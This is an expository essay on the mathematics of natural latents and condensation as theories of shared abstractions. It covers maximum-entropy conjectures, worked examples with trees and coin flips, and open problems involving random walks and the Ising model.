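The earlier definitions always give a result. The smallest summary, as defined in 2020, exists for any system, and resampling a finite system always conserves some definite amount of information, possibly none. But a system has no natural latent when mediation and redundancy conflict, as they do for the two grafted trees.

The old guarantee was weaker than it sounds, since the answer could be a complete copy of the system, as with the two fair coins and the note of whether they matched. It is also useful for a definition to be able to fail, as a reader of the 2023 post explained. Given a thousand trees, a procedure for finding abstractions should return the concept of a tree. Given two hundred each of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers, it shouldn't return a concept covering them all, even though they are probably correlated in some way.

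### Small summaries and maximum entropy

Wentworth had also hoped that summaries would be small, and that they would have a particular mathematical form. On size, the 2025 definition gives a modest guarantee that the Telephone Theorem did not. Because we can read the latent from any chunk,

H(Λ) ≤ H(Xᵢ) + ε for every i,

so the latent is hardly larger than the smallest chunk. If we divide a system into a thousand chunks of equal entropy, the latent contains about a thousandth of their combined entropy at most. In a chain of perfect copies, the latent is an entire layer and reaches this limit. The guarantee is much too weak to explain why a dozen numbers are enough for a water bottle.

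Wentworth hoped for a *maximum entropy* form, in which a distribution spreads its probability as evenly as it can while keeping certain averages fixed. The standard distribution over the states of a warm gas has this form, with the average energy fixed. His first attempt to derive it failed along with the theorem about locality, and in December 2023 he and Lorell conjectured another version.

Let X′ again be the collection of chunks after a single simultaneous redraw. The new chunks are exactly independent given the old ones. If the system has a good natural latent, then X′ should be one too, so the old chunks are nearly independent given the new ones. The only direct dependences then run between an old chunk and a new one. If every combination of values has positive probability, the Hammersley–Clifford theorem turns this into

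P[X, X′] = (1/Z) exp( Σᵢⱼ φᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, X′ⱼ) ),

with one function φᵢⱼ for each pair of an old and a new chunk, and a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Given X′, the logarithm of the probability of X would be a sum of separate contributions from the chunks, apart from a constant, much as the energy of a gas is approximately a sum over its parts.

The condition that every combination of values has positive probability rules out the interesting cases, because dependent chunks can have an exact natural latent only if some combinations are impossible. For example, if one part of a gas in equilibrium is at 10 degrees, another part can't be at 20.

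The problem already appears with two chunks. The variables X₁, X′₁, X₂ and X′₂ make a ring, in which each old chunk has links only to the two new ones. Starting from four zeros, turning the variables into ones in order round the ring and then back into zeros in the same order gives eight patterns, which we take to be equally likely. The two old chunks are then independent given the two new ones, and the two new ones are independent given the old. But the distribution is not a product of one factor for each link. Every linked pair takes all four combinations of values, so such a product would give positive probability to all sixteen patterns, including the eight that never occur. These patterns can't come from redrawing chunks, so the example refutes only the general argument. Wentworth and Lorell asked whether some version of that argument still works, and whether the exceptions fall into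 a few recognisable kinds.

### Setting a variable instead of seeing it

The interventional half of the 2020 definition has no counterpart in the later theory. Two gears fixed to one shaft can have the same joint distribution as two dials that receive the same radio signal, and so the same natural latent. But forcing one gear to turn faster speeds up the other, while pushing one dial's needle doesn't move the other's.

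The arrows in Wentworth and Lorell's diagrams describe a given distribution, so an arrow from Λ to X₁ doesn't mean that Λ causes X₁. One possible remedy is to include experiments among the observables, so that a chunk records whether someone pushed the needle as well as what the dial showed. Alice and Bob would then have to agree about the results of pushing needles too, but only for the experiments in the chunks, whereas the 2020 condition covered every setting of the distant variables.

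### Concepts that only some chunks share

The problem with the two oaks and the pine came from requiring a single latent for all the chunks. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, allows one latent for every subset of the variables. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) compares it to an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is labeled with the questions it helps answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching label. The best arrangement keeps the total weight of the fetched notebooks as low as possible, so material that two answers share belongs in its own notebook.

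In the version with random variables, let Y_A be the latent for the subset A. We must be able to reconstruct each variable from the latents whose subsets contain it. The cost of a set of variables S is

Σ H(Y_A | all latents for larger subsets that contain A),

where the sum runs over every A that overlaps S. This cost can't be less than H(X_S), and a condensation is *perfect* if the two are equal for every S.

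Suppose each tree in our example has 50 bits of detail of its own. One latent holds the 1,000 bits of general facts, another holds the 100 bits about oaks, and each tree has its own latent for whatever remains. That is 50 bits for each oak and 150 for the pine, because no other tree shares the 100 bits about pines. The latents needed for the two oaks total 1,000 + 100 + 50 + 50 = 1,200 bits, which is exactly the oaks' joint entropy, and the totals for the other combinations of trees also equal their joint entropies. If we put everything into one latent for all three trees, we would need 1,350 bits to describe the pine alone, although the pine contains only 1,150.

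Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, show how to get from each theory to the other. Any natural latent gives a condensation if we use it as the latent for the whole set, use the chunks themselves as the latents for single variables, and leave the others empty. This at most doubles the error. In the other direction, for any subset of the variables in a condensation, the latents that contribute to more than one of them together form a weak natural latent over that subset. They form a strong one only if the variables have almost no structure that some of them share and others lack. The facts about oaks and trees together are a strong natural latent over the two oaks, but only a weak one over all three trees.

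Gillen and Chiang illustrate this with 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two groups. Their latents include the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the general shape the clusters share. The costs are close to the minimum because one point is enough to locate its cluster fairly well.

Two people with perfect condensations of the same variables agree on each latent taken together with the latents for all larger subsets that contain its own, though not necessarily on each latent separately. So they would have the same idea of an oak, including what oaks have in common with other trees, even if one of them repeated some general facts about trees in the latent for oaks. Condensation still needs someone to choose the variables. According to *Condensation and relevance* (2026), it has the same aim as natural latents, which is to get from agreement on a few given variables,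 such as instrument readings, to agreement on abstract concepts.

Condensation doesn't restore guaranteed existence either. Demski points out that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately. Two fair coin flips and a record of whether they matched are a standard example. In a perfect condensation, any variable that a latent contributes to must reveal the latent. No two of these variables share any information, so a shared latent would contain no information, and three separate latents would take three bits to describe a system that contains two.

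An older idea, from the statistician Cosma Shalizi, keeps both distance and existence. For each point in a system that changes over time, he considers all the earlier events that could have influenced it and all the later events it could influence. Two histories of earlier events belong to the same *local causal state* if they lead to the same predictions about the later ones. This is close to the smallest summary of 2020, with distance defined by influence through time. Shalizi conjectured that the states themselves form a local system, which resembles what Wentworth wanted from his failed theorem. But each state summarises a single point for prediction, so the results about translation between Alice and Bob don't directly apply.

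Eisenstat (2026) also brings distance into condensation in *Research directions in condensation*. He no longer requires a single variable to reveal a latent, only a large enough part of the latent's subset. In his example, each observation is the sum of two rolls, made with different dice from a collection of biased dice. One sum gives little information about either die, but many sums reveal all the biases.

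When a latent describes the shape of a region in a picture, the number of observations is a poor measure of how much they reveal about it. A hundred colour samples from one corner reveal less about the shape than a hundred spread across the region. Eisenstat therefore lets us decide when one set of observations "almost contains" another, for example when every point of the second lies within a certain radius of a point of the first. This makes distance part of the definition again. He admits it is unclear where this relation should come from, and he doubts that ordinary pictures will satisfy the resulting conditions. For example, a tree and one of its branches may be too close in scale for the samples to be dense enough to determine the tree's approximate shape without depending on the shape of the branch.

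His test cases are systems with no clear gap between scales, such as a random walk, where each position is one step up or down from the last. We can summarise a walk of 1,000 steps by its positions at a few chosen times, then add times between those, and so on. Suppose one person's summary includes the position at step 500, which is typically about 22 steps from the starting position, and another's includes the positions at steps 490 and 530 instead. The second person can work out the position at step 500 only to within about 2.7 steps. Each latent in one summary corresponds roughly to a few in the other, and none match one to one.

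The harder case is the Ising model, a simplified magnet made of tiny spins that point up or down, near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism. Its large domains contain smaller islands, which contain still smaller ones, all with similar shapes. For the fast and slow bits, we could place the chunks twenty steps apart, where the short-range information had gone and the long-range information had not, but the magnet has no such distance. Physicists describe such a system with *renormalisation*, replacing blocks of spins with coarser variables, which they can do in different ways. Eisenstat asks how closely the theorem about agreement would tie two such descriptions together, but he has no analysis yet.
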